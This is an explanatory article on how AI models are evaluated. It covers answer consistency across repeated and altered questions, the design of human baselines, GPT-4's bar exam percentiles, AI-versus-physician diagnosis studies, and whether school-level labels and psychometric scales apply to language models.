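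### Easy questions chosen because models failed them

A seed could enter the exam only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers filtered the variants the same way, using seven models. They also looked for "shock value", meaning that a failure by a frontier model would seem absurd. So, much like SimpleBench, the exam is a collection of questions that models were already known to sometimes get wrong.

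The share of everyday requests that GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong is therefore probably much lower than the 7.6% implied by its score, even when people word the requests in several ways and repeat them.

The filter was also based on older models' failures. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their low scores can't simply be the result of choosing questions those models had failed. These newer models share some of the older ones' weaknesses, but this is changing quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not on either panel, had a family score of 54.2%, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas reported that Google is running a public contest, open until 15 December, to find more everyday questions that models get wrong. Adding such questions would make the exam harder again, and scores on the new version would not be comparable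 with those on the old one.

### Whether people would be right every time

Four people attempted each seed once, with pen and paper or a plain notepad. They answered the 315 seeds that were still candidates correctly 80.3% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then removed the 64 questions that fewer than three people had solved, and quality checks reduced the rest to 136. People answered those correctly 90.8% of the time. This figure is probably a little too high, because questions that two or more people missed by chance had already been removed.

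Even so, it is lower than the 96% to 98% that the top five models scored on a single attempt. The reviewer blamed nearly all the human errors on the people rather than flaws in the questions. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, for example, three people out of four left one out or added one.

Nobody asked people to repeat the questions or try the variants, so there is no human family score. If someone was right 90.8% of the time and their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. People would probably do better, since their errors are likely to cluster too, although boredom could cause extra mistakes on later attempts. The data don't show that people would get these questions right every time, or that they would be more consistent than the best models.

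Human error doesn't explain the models' failures, though. The models' average family score was 64.0% on the 86 families where all four people solved the seed, slightly below the 66.8% on the families where one person missed it. Among the candidate questions, people were also most accurate on the visual ones, where the models were least accurate.

### Changing the question instead of repeating it

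GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether models still answer correctly when the names and numbers in GSM8K's school mathematics problems are changed. For example, a baker who fills four trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 might instead fill five trays with 14 each and sell 33. A model that has learned the method should find the new answer (37) as easily as the old one (18). Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed, which suggested that some of their success came from familiarity with the published problems.

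Current models seem to handle changes of this kind well in short text problems. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra had a family score of 98.3% on the 40 families of mathematical and procedural tasks, and two Gemini 4 models scored 97.5%. This doesn't repeat GSM-Symbolic's test, however, because only three of the families are plain arithmetic and the seeds were new, so no model could have memorised a published original.

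Another way to test for memorisation is to change a detail in a familiar question so that the usual answer is wrong. In a well-known riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the boat holds all three, the farmer needs only one crossing, but a model might still give the usual answer of seven. Kelly and colleagues found that models answered the familiar version of a question, or accepted a false premise, in 8% of their wrong answers. That is less than 1% of all attempts, on questions chosen to trip models up.

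Most of the recent tests with altered questions use difficult material, such as competition mathematics. Kelly and colleagues say that their test is the first to use both repeated and altered questions for elementary tasks with text and images.

### Consistency in agents

The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools. In the test, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and carries out requests such as refunds. Before τ-bench, researchers mostly used pass@k, which measures only whether a model can succeed at least once.

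In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task from τ-bench and GAIA, the test of assistants' work that often requires several steps. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the random choice of tokens, though results can still vary because of rounding and changes in server load. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Such errors are especially damaging to pass^k, because a model that answers correctly will fail every run if the answer key is wrong.

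Outcome consistency measures how predictable an agent's results are, whether right or wrong, while pass^k counts only results that are predictably right. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average across all tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, as do five failures, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

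Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take similar actions in each run but in a different order. They handled faulty tools fairly well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

The researchers also calculated an overall reliability score from agents' consistency, their resistance to such changes, and how well they judged their own chances of being right. Across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the GPT-6 generation, so its results don't show how consistent today's agents are.

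Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, and the difference affects what people can safely use them for. One objection is that consistency will follow as models become more capable, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but argue that agents are far from reaching it on realistic tasks.

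### Which uses need consistency

One success is enough when a correct answer is easy to recognise. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 50 attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one proof, and a program that checks proofs can discard the failures. The same approach works for software with good automated tests. For these uses, pass@k is the right measure, as long as the attempts differ enough to make another try worthwhile.

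A user who can't check answers can ask several times and take the most common one. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, the majority of three answers is right 97.2% of the time. But if the model always gets a particular question wrong, asking again just repeats the mistake. Majority voting would therefore improve GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Humanity's First Exam only slightly, because most of its errors were on questions it almost never solved.

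Consistency matters most when the output takes effect without anyone checking it. Rabanser and colleagues compare a coding assistant, whose suggestions a programmer reviews, with a customer service chatbot that acts on its own. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Consistency also matters in long tasks, because one bad step can spoil the result. An agent with a 97% chance of success at each independent step has less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake.

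Human review helps only if the reviewer notices the errors. In about 40% of failures on Humanity's First Exam, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which is easy to miss in a long list. An agent could instead flag the cases it is unsure about. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right overall. On GAIA, however, newer models were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.

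Some uses call for variety. Someone who asks twice for ten café names probably wants ten new ones the second time. A low consistency score is no reason to avoid a model for this kind of work.

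## Human level and the choice of comparison group

A human baseline applies only to the people who took the test and the conditions they took it under. Different people or conditions can give a very different score. The human score for Humanity's First Exam comes from four people, ClockBench's from five and SimpleBench's from nine, yet news reports tend to present such figures as results for "humans" in general.

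Nearly all adults can work out 3,847 × 629 with a calculator. Many would get it right in five minutes with pen and paper, but almost nobody could do it in their head in ten seconds. A model that gets such multiplications right 60% of the time is therefore well below human level if people can use a calculator, and far above it if they have to answer in their head in ten seconds.

Anyone who claims that a model has reached human level has to state who the people were and what tools, time and incentives they had. Someone paid a fixed fee per question earns more by hurrying, while a law graduate whose job depends on an exam has studied for months. Time limits can be tight even in large studies. UK Biobank, a health study of British adults aged 40 to 69, gave participants two minutes for 13 reasoning questions, as Romero and colleagues describe. At about nine seconds per question, a low score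 may reflect slow reading rather than weak reasoning.

### How researchers report human baselines

Readers often can't find out any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text together. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. One other gave the screen resolution, which matters because a person looking for a small detail in a photograph may well miss it on a low-resolution screen.

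*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, by Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025), reviews human baselines and provides recommendations and a reporting checklist. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list three of the widespread faults the review documents: samples of people that are small or chosen for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

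The average score of a convenience sample, such as the researchers' own students, may be far from that of adults in general. Testing people and models on different questions can be just as misleading. Suppose people score 90% on 100 easy questions, and a model scores 85% on the same questions and 70% on 100 hard ones. If a report compares the people's 90% with the model's overall average of 77.5%, people appear to lead by 12.5 points, although they lead by only 5 points on the questions both answered.

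*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, is an example of fuller reporting. Developers who follow it state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. They also report any differences between the people's test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and offer another point of reference, such as experts' judgement or earlier models' scores.

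### A rank in a group or a fixed standard

Even a carefully reported baseline can support two kinds of claim, one about rank within a group and one about meeting a fixed standard. A percentile is the share of a group that scores lower than a given test-taker, so it depends on the group as much as on the test-taker. A runner who beats 90% of the field in a village race might beat only 10% in a national final with the same time. A driving examiner, by contrast, applies a fixed standard and passes everyone who drives safely enough, however well the other candidates drove. Testing specialists call a percentile norm-referenced and a fixed pass mark criterion-referenced.

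"Human level" can mean reaching a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, or ranking at a certain point among human test-takers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it made both kinds of claim about a simulated US bar exam, saying that the model had passed and that its score was around the top 10% of test-takers.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam to decide who may practise law. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from essays and practical writing tasks. OpenAI reported a score of 298 for GPT-4 (some accounts give 297).

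Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the top-10% figure. OpenAI had not documented it, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The closest match he found was a chart from Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in the February 2019 exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took it in Illinois were retaking it.

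He then compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups. These are the resulting percentiles.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution of scores for those groups. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 287.6, which he took from official data. He worked out the spread from New York's pass rate with the formula

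σ = (x − μ) / z

where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the point on a standard normal curve that matches the share of people who failed.

On that curve, about 31% of first-time test-takers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Leaving out those who failed removes 31 of every 100 people. Of the 69 who remain, 62 − 31 = 31 scored below GPT-4, and 31/69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which is its estimate for a score of 300.)

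GPT-4's answers were the same in every row. Its rank fell from the top tenth to just below the middle because the comparison group got stronger. The February comparison is literally true, since those people did take the exam, but few readers would have guessed that "test-takers" meant mostly people who had failed before. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez considers first-time test-takers the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the claim is about actual lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers who originally gave GPT-4 the exam rejected his conclusion.

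The claim that GPT-4 passed the exam is much more secure, because it doesn't depend on who else took it. Pass marks range from 260 to 272 depending on the state, according to Fast Company Middle East, and GPT-4's score was high enough to pass in every state (Tech Brew, 2024).

GPT-4's pass on the bar exam depends on its score being right, and Martínez had doubts about the essay mark. The researchers who marked the essays were lawyers but didn't report any training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with examples of good answers instead of using an official marking guide, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. These doubts matter much more for GPT-4's percentile than for its pass, which would stand unless the essay mark was badly wrong. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 114 on the essays to pass in the strictest state, and the researchers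 had given it 140. On Martínez's curve, a score of 114 would be near the bottom 5% of first-time test-takers.

The prompt also affected GPT-4's rank. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost the same average as the original researchers (75.6% against 75.7%). But GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the questions correctly with a bare instruction and 79.5% with detailed instructions that included sample questions and answers. The detailed prompt raised its rank from the 64th to the 87th percentile among first-time test-takers.

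It is harder to give people and models the same tools. People take the bar exam without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect has books with it, because its parameters store so much of its training text. Whether this is unfair depends on what the score is used to claim. A large memory is not evidence that a model reasons like a lawyer, but it does help a client who wants a correct answer.

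Percentiles also don't show the distance between scores. Among first-time test-takers, going from 290 to 300 raises someone by 11 percentile points, while going from 360 to 370 raises them by only one. Once a model beats nearly everyone in the group, its percentile can hardly rise, however much the model improves. This limit matters more for the strongest current models than it did for GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

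### Doctors and very hard cases

In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases. Generalist physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of the study in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file answers each request. If the file has no result for a test, the model makes up a realistic one, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong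 one to order. A second language model compares the diagnosis with the published one and gives it one to five points. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same under either diagnosis.

In that version, MAI-DxO reached 85.5% at its most accurate setting, while physicians with a median of 12 years' experience got 20%. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* reports that these physicians worked without colleagues or reference materials. The physicians who scored 36% in the published study did have reference materials. This may explain much of the difference between the two physician scores, although other changes between the versions could also have contributed.

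These cases are far harder than generalists' usual work, so their score of 36% doesn't mean that they misdiagnose most of their patients. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a smaller gap on more typical emergency cases, with 80% for the AI and 47% for physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study of emergency diagnosis with a still smaller gap, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The two studies used different systems, doctors and cases, so the size of the AI's lead over "doctors" in one can't be applied to the other.

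A generalist would normally refer a patient with a very puzzling illness to a specialist, so specialists would probably score higher than 36%. But a fair specialist baseline is hard to design, because the cases cover many fields and matching each one to the right specialist would give away part of the answer. For example, a cancer specialist who receives a patient with an unexplained fever has good reason to suspect cancer. A fairer test would let a generalist start each case and call in specialists when needed, as in a hospital.

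MAI-DxO also works as a team, which the physicians did not. One language model plays five doctors, who between them propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge the leading theory, keep costs down and check for mistakes. If five generalists each had an independent 36% chance of finding the diagnosis, at least one would find it in 1 − 0.64⁵ = 89% of cases. A real team would surely do worse than this, because doctors tend to find the same cases hard, and the group would have to recognise the right diagnosis when somebody suggested it. Still, a team could plausibly do much better than a doctor working alone.

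The AI's lead doesn't come mainly from its simulated team, though. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without one, partly by ordering tests freely, at an estimated $7,850 per case compared with the physicians' $2,963. A doctor who ordered as many tests might also have found more diagnoses. Nori and colleagues answer this objection well with a cheaper setting of MAI-DxO, which scored 79.9% at an average cost of $2,397.

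Generalists are the right comparison for a patient who would otherwise see only a generalist. A hospital with specialists on call needs to compare the system with its own teams. It would also want to know how well those teams do when they use the system, since a doctor is more likely to work with AI than either is to work alone.

### Measuring against the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose a four-step method that uses the world's population as the comparison group for every test. Evaluators would report what share of people could succeed at the hardest tasks a model can do, instead of reporting that the model beat some students or doctors.

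1. **Collect questions with known human results.** These come from PISA, an OECD test of 15-year-olds; from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8; and from three other sources, including UK Biobank. The researchers used only questions that need no picture.
2. **Rate what each question demands.** A language model does this with the ADeLe scales.
3. **Estimate the world's success rate.** A language model receives the question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who succeeded. It then estimates how many people worldwide would succeed, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for how much people forget after school.
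4. **Turn the rate into a level.** If p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is a chosen base, the level is L = −log_B(p).

With B = 10, a question that one person in ten could answer has level 1, and a question that one in a thousand could answer has level 3. Each additional level means that a tenth as many people could answer. The scale can therefore distinguish between high abilities whose percentiles would all be close to 100.

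One PISA question about a man's footprints gives the formula n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps he takes per minute and P is the length of his pace in metres. Pupils have to work out the walking speed of Bernard, whose pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps per minute, so he covers 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres per minute, or about 5.4 kilometres per hour.

Only 19% of the pupils got this right. If the same share of the world's population could do it, its level would be −log₁₀(0.19) = 0.72. The true share is probably lower, since the world includes small children, adults who never went to secondary school and adults who have forgotten how to use a formula. At 10% the level would be 1.00, at 5% it would be 1.30 and at 1% it would be 2.00. Each halving of the share adds 0.30. (The paper also uses a version of the formula that adds half a level, which would put the 19% question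 at 1.22, so levels are comparable only if they come from the same version.)

### Whether a language model can estimate human ability

The third step relies on a language model's guess, but Romero and colleagues argue that such guesses can be tested. They gave language models the results from part of a sample, such as the younger participants or a single country, and asked the models to estimate the success rate of the whole sample, which the researchers already knew.

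For ICAR, a set of short reasoning tests that anyone can use, the estimates were good, with an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points. Assuming that the whole sample would do as well as the part gave an average error of about 7 points, so the adjustment helped. For PISA, the average error was 9 to 11 points. An error of 11 points in either direction could put the footprints question anywhere from level 0.52 to 1.10.

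For TIMSS the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the adjustment often made the estimates less accurate. The language models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted results of single countries correlated at 0.83. The estimates' correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to represent the whole world, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

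These tests are also easier than the real task, because estimating results for a whole sample from part of it requires less extrapolation than estimating them for all of humanity from a sample of schoolchildren. Nobody has world results to check the estimates against. On the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual success rates by about 9 percentage points on average, while those from four other language models differed by 43 to 45 points, so at least some of the estimates must be wrong.

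Romero and colleagues also respond to the objection that measuring people on a scale made from people is circular. They point out that we could define a unit of length as the average human foot and then use it to measure feet as well as other objects. The analogy is sound in that any agreed unit will do, but finding the average requires measuring enough feet, and for most of the world their method uses a language model's estimates instead of measurements. They present their work as a first step and expect better data and models to reduce the errors. They also note that the models' Western bias could end up in a scale presented as universal.

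The same analysis showed that one base doesn't suit every ability. Moving up one ADeLe level divided the estimated share of people who would succeed by about 32 for volume (how much work a question takes), about 5 for knowledge and about 1.3 for spatial reasoning. A model at level 4 in two abilities may therefore be very rare by human standards in one and fairly ordinary in the other. The finding that AI's knowledge ranks above its other abilities depends on correcting for these differences. The researchers don't list the AI scores behind that finding, so it is hard to tell how far ahead knowledge is or which models this applies to.

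Using the whole world as the comparison group also makes "human level" easier to reach, because the group includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest placing narrower groups on the same scale, so that a reader could also compare a model with, say, educated adults. The scale also has an upper limit. With B = 10, a question that only one person on Earth could answer has a level of about 9.9, and a problem that nobody has solved has no level.

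## School and college levels as a scale for AI

A level on the world-population scale that Romero and colleagues propose means, for example, that one person in a thousand could do a task. "College level" is easier to picture because most readers have met plenty of college students. They picture much more than exam results, so the school scale works for AI only if models that pass the exams can also do the other things students at that level can do.

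### What a school level tells us about a person

Someone finishing high school in the United States has usually spent 12 or 13 years in class and studied English, mathematics, science and history. They can also do many things that no final exam tests, such as copying a list without losing an item, remembering on Friday what the teacher said on Monday, and noticing that the exam paper is missing a page. An examiner would learn little from adding questions on these skills, because nearly every candidate would get them right. An exam therefore tests only what candidates have learned most recently, and people who read the result assume that candidates also have the more basic skills.

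The assumption is usually safe for people, although those who have reached a school level may know or be able to do less than its name suggests. Fewer than one in five of the 15-year-olds who took PISA solved the footprints problem, and many graduates would now fail a history exam they passed at 17.

The argument for applying school levels to AI has three premises:

1. Tasks have a single order of difficulty, which is the same for people and models.
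2. Whoever passes at one level would also pass at every level below it.
3. Exam success goes together with wider ability, including abilities that the exam doesn't test.

If all three conditions hold, a model that passes a college exam can do roughly what a college student can. Otherwise, "college level" describes only the exam's difficulty.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Louis Guttman described a perfect ladder of this kind, now called a Guttman scale. Anyone who gets a hard question right also gets every easier one right, so the total score is enough to tell exactly which questions a person solved. Someone with three out of five must have solved the three easiest. School mathematics comes fairly close to this in people, because later skills use earlier ones. *Position* (2023), a paper arguing that AI evaluation should borrow from human testing, gives the example of algebra, which typically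 builds on arithmetic. The ladder is much weaker across subjects, since understanding the French Revolution doesn't require chemistry. Pupils advance in both together because schools require every subject.

### The old warning about grade-equivalent scores

Teachers faced a version of this problem long before AI, with grade-equivalent scores. A grade-equivalent score gives a pupil's test result as the school grade, in years and months, at which a typical pupil gets the same result. Suppose a fourth-grader takes a 40-question mathematics test written for fourth grade. These invented figures show the typical score at the start of each grade.

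| Grade | Typical score on the fourth-grade test |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 24 |
| 5.0 | 29 |
| 6.0 | 32 |
| 7.0 | 34 |

A fourth-grader who gets 34 right receives a grade equivalent of 7.0. This means the child did fourth-grade work about as accurately as a typical seventh-grader would. Parents may conclude that the child is ready for seventh-grade mathematics, but the test contained none, and the child may never have seen a negative number. The publisher may not have tested any seventh-graders, since some grade equivalents come from extending the curve beyond the grades that took the test. The number of right answers separating one grade from the next also shrinks near the top of the scale, where two more right answers on this test raise the grade equivalent by a whole year.

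In 1981 the International Reading Association urged people who give standardised reading tests to stop reporting grade equivalents. The scores stayed in use because parents find them easy to understand.

The parents wrongly assume that a fourth-grader who has mastered easy work can also do harder work. With AI, people usually make the opposite mistake. A model that passes a college exam has answered questions that really are at college level, but its users may wrongly assume that it can also do easier things the exam didn't test.

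### Whether people and models find the same tasks hard

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing easy because their brains evolved to do it, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. The paradox still describes robots fairly well. In the November 2026 tests of simulated humanoids, language models could add a number on an abacus but never got any laundry into the washing machine.

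AI is also uneven at office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, gave this unevenness its usual name. On 18 tasks that involved developing and marketing a new product, consultants who used GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced results about 40% better in quality than those without it. Another task required consultants to recommend a strategy by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Those without AI got this right about 84% of the time, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

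Both kinds of task were realistic work for the same profession, so a label such as "junior consultant level" would not have shown which tasks GPT-4 would help with and which it would harm. However, the researchers chose the strategy task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the study shows that such tasks existed in 2023 but not how common they were. It also measured people working with a model rather than the model alone.

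Language models failed more often on items that people considered harder in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues. The researchers tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that included adding numbers, solving anagrams and answering questions about geography and science. Success rates followed the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses for people. These results are some of the best evidence that how hard people find a task predicts AI errors, although the paper is better known for the opposite finding. Romero and colleagues cite the results as evidence that errors in people and AI systems correlate, provided that researchers find a good measure of difficulty.

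Zhou and colleagues found no set of easy tasks on which models could be trusted completely. Even the strongest models failed some of the easiest items, and newer models had improved mostly on the harder ones. Newer models also gave wrong answers in cases where older models had avoided answering.

These two findings are compatible, as a small change to the item response formula shows:

P(correct) = d / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

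As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is discrimination. The new number, d, is the highest success rate the test-taker can reach, however easy the task. If d is 0.95, harder tasks still have lower success rates, so the order of difficulty holds, but the test-taker fails one in twenty of even the easiest tasks. For a careful adult, d is close to 1 on most simple tasks. When we say someone works at a certain school level, we assume both the order of difficulty and a d close to 1. Zhou and colleagues' results support the first assumption much better than the second.

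A newer comparison found that some tasks that are harder for people are easier for models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared their results with data from people. Models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75.0% of the time, compared with 32.7% for people. They correctly repeated three digits backwards 61.1% of the time, compared with 96.1% for people.

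Part of this reversal comes from the change of format. People had to hold the digits in memory, while models had them in the text throughout, so a model could repeat nine digits by copying them. This makes it odder that models had trouble reversing three digits that were also in the text. The format less easily explains the results on a text version of the Stroop task, in which the model has to name a colour label and ignore a word that may conflict with it. Conflict reduced people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5%, and the models' from 92.6% to 55.5%.

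All but three of the models answered without reasoning first, and the largest had 141 billion parameters, so current frontier models would almost certainly do much better. The finding that larger models generally scored higher, but were not consistently more like people, may hold up longer. If models developed as children do, a larger model should have made fewer mistakes, and those mistakes should have been more like an adult's.

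### Exam results sorted by school stage

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did more than any other document to make school exams a measure of AI. It listed results on dozens of exams alongside human percentiles. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 included similar tables. Some of GPT-4's results follow, arranged by who normally takes the exam.

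| Exam | Who normally takes it | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 10, a mathematics contest | Pupils up to grade 10 | 30 out of 150 |
| AMC 12, a harder version | Pupils up to grade 12 | 60 out of 150 |
| AP English Language | High-school students seeking college credit | 2 out of 5 |
| AP Biology | High-school students seeking college credit | 5 out of 5 |
| SAT Math | College applicants | 700 out of 800 |
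| GRE Verbal | Graduate-school applicants | 169 out of 170 |
| GRE Writing | Graduate-school applicants | 4 out of 6 |

GPT-4 did better on the contest for older pupils than on the AMC 10, which is for younger pupils. On the AMC 10, it scored less than the 37.5 points a blank paper would have earned. But each contest has only 25 questions. If GPT-4 answered all of them, it got 5 right on the AMC 10 and 10 right on the other contest, a difference that could be due to chance.

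GPT-4 came within a point of a perfect score on GRE Verbal, a test for people entering graduate school, but got a 2 on a high-school AP English exam for which most colleges want at least a 3. The difference in format probably explains this. GRE Verbal is multiple-choice, while essays make up more than half of the AP English mark, and GPT-4's middling GRE Writing score fits this explanation. For GPT-4, the kind of answer an exam required could matter more than the stage of schooling.

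Researchers soon turned exams into benchmarks. AGIEval, which Wanjun Zhong and colleagues released in 2023, draws on entrance exams for American and Chinese universities, law school admission tests and mathematics contests. GPT-4 scored 95% on its SAT mathematics questions and 92.5% on the English test of the Chinese university entrance exam. C-Eval, from the same year, is closer to a school scale because its questions are set at middle school, high school, college and professional levels. It has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, covering 52 subjects. GPT-4 was the only model in the original study to average above 60%.

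An average over four stages hides whether a model's scores fall from one stage to the next, which matters most for naming a level. A model could average 60% by scoring 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% at successive stages, or by scoring 60% at every stage. The first set of scores puts the model somewhere around college level, but the second doesn't match any level, because the model fails the same share of middle-school questions as professional ones.

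In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad is a high-school exam in the sense that high-school pupils enter it, but most university graduates couldn't solve a single problem. Calling an exam "high-school level" can mean that typical pupils should pass it or only that pupils may enter.

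Frontier models of late 2026 can do research-level mathematics, so they would very probably pass ordinary written exams at every stage of school and college. The premise that success at one level implies success at the levels below may therefore now be true for written exams. The remaining failures are mostly on tasks that examiners leave out because pupils can already do them, such as reading a clock or counting objects in a picture.

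### Whether an exam measures the same thing in people and models

The premise that exam success goes with wider ability depends on what the exam measures in each group. Testing specialists call the condition measurement invariance. A test meets it if people or models with the same ability, but from different groups, have the same chance of each possible score. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition:

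F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ (xi) is the ability, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of scores. People with the same ability should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A word problem about cricket breaks this condition if pupils who know the game find it easier than equally able pupils who don't.

Researchers usually check a weaker version with factor analysis. They add a constant to the formula from the discussion of general capability:

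xⱼ = mⱼ + lⱼf + eⱼ

The constant mⱼ is the expected score on test j when the hidden factor f is zero, lⱼ is the loading, and eⱼ is the error. A test has metric invariance if only the loadings are equal in both groups, and scalar invariance if the constants are equal too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires scalar invariance before anyone interprets a difference between groups as a difference in ability.

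Suppose that exam scores follow 10 + 0.8f for people and 50 + 0.4f for models, where f is ability, because models have memorised much of the subject. A score of 74 then corresponds to an ability of 80 in a person but only 60 in a model. A table that converts exam scores into school levels using data from people would therefore rate the model too high.

Most checks of invariance between people and language models have used personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), a study led by Sühr, found that the loadings from models' answers differed substantially from those for people. *GYROval* (2026) reports a result by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. These questionnaires contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with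 the other. The two kinds of statement correlated between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in models, which means that models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Bias of this sort accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% in models' answers.

A questionnaire can fail in this way and still score well on a standard measure of consistency between questions. This happened in a study described in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), where the pattern of factors found in people was missing.

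School exam questions, by contrast, have right answers, so a habit of agreeing can't produce a high score. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compares 18 models with American pupils on 549 multiple-choice questions in reading, US history and economics. The questions come from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Its organisers publish an item response curve for each question, fitted to pupils' answers. The researchers used these curves to calculate an average pupil's chance of answering correctly and compared it with the probability each model gave to the right answer.

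If the curves applied to both groups, the two sets of probabilities should have risen and fallen together. Real pupils' success rates correlated almost perfectly with the curves. The models' correlations were mostly low, and on some fourth-grade history questions they were negative, meaning that the models tended to be more confident on questions that pupils found harder. The models' correlations were higher on a set of 504 reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. On the easiest of the set's four levels, their confidence correlated between 0.32 and 0.56 with the share of learners who got each question right, so the learners' results account for only about 10% to 31% of the variation in the models' confidence (the square of the correlation).

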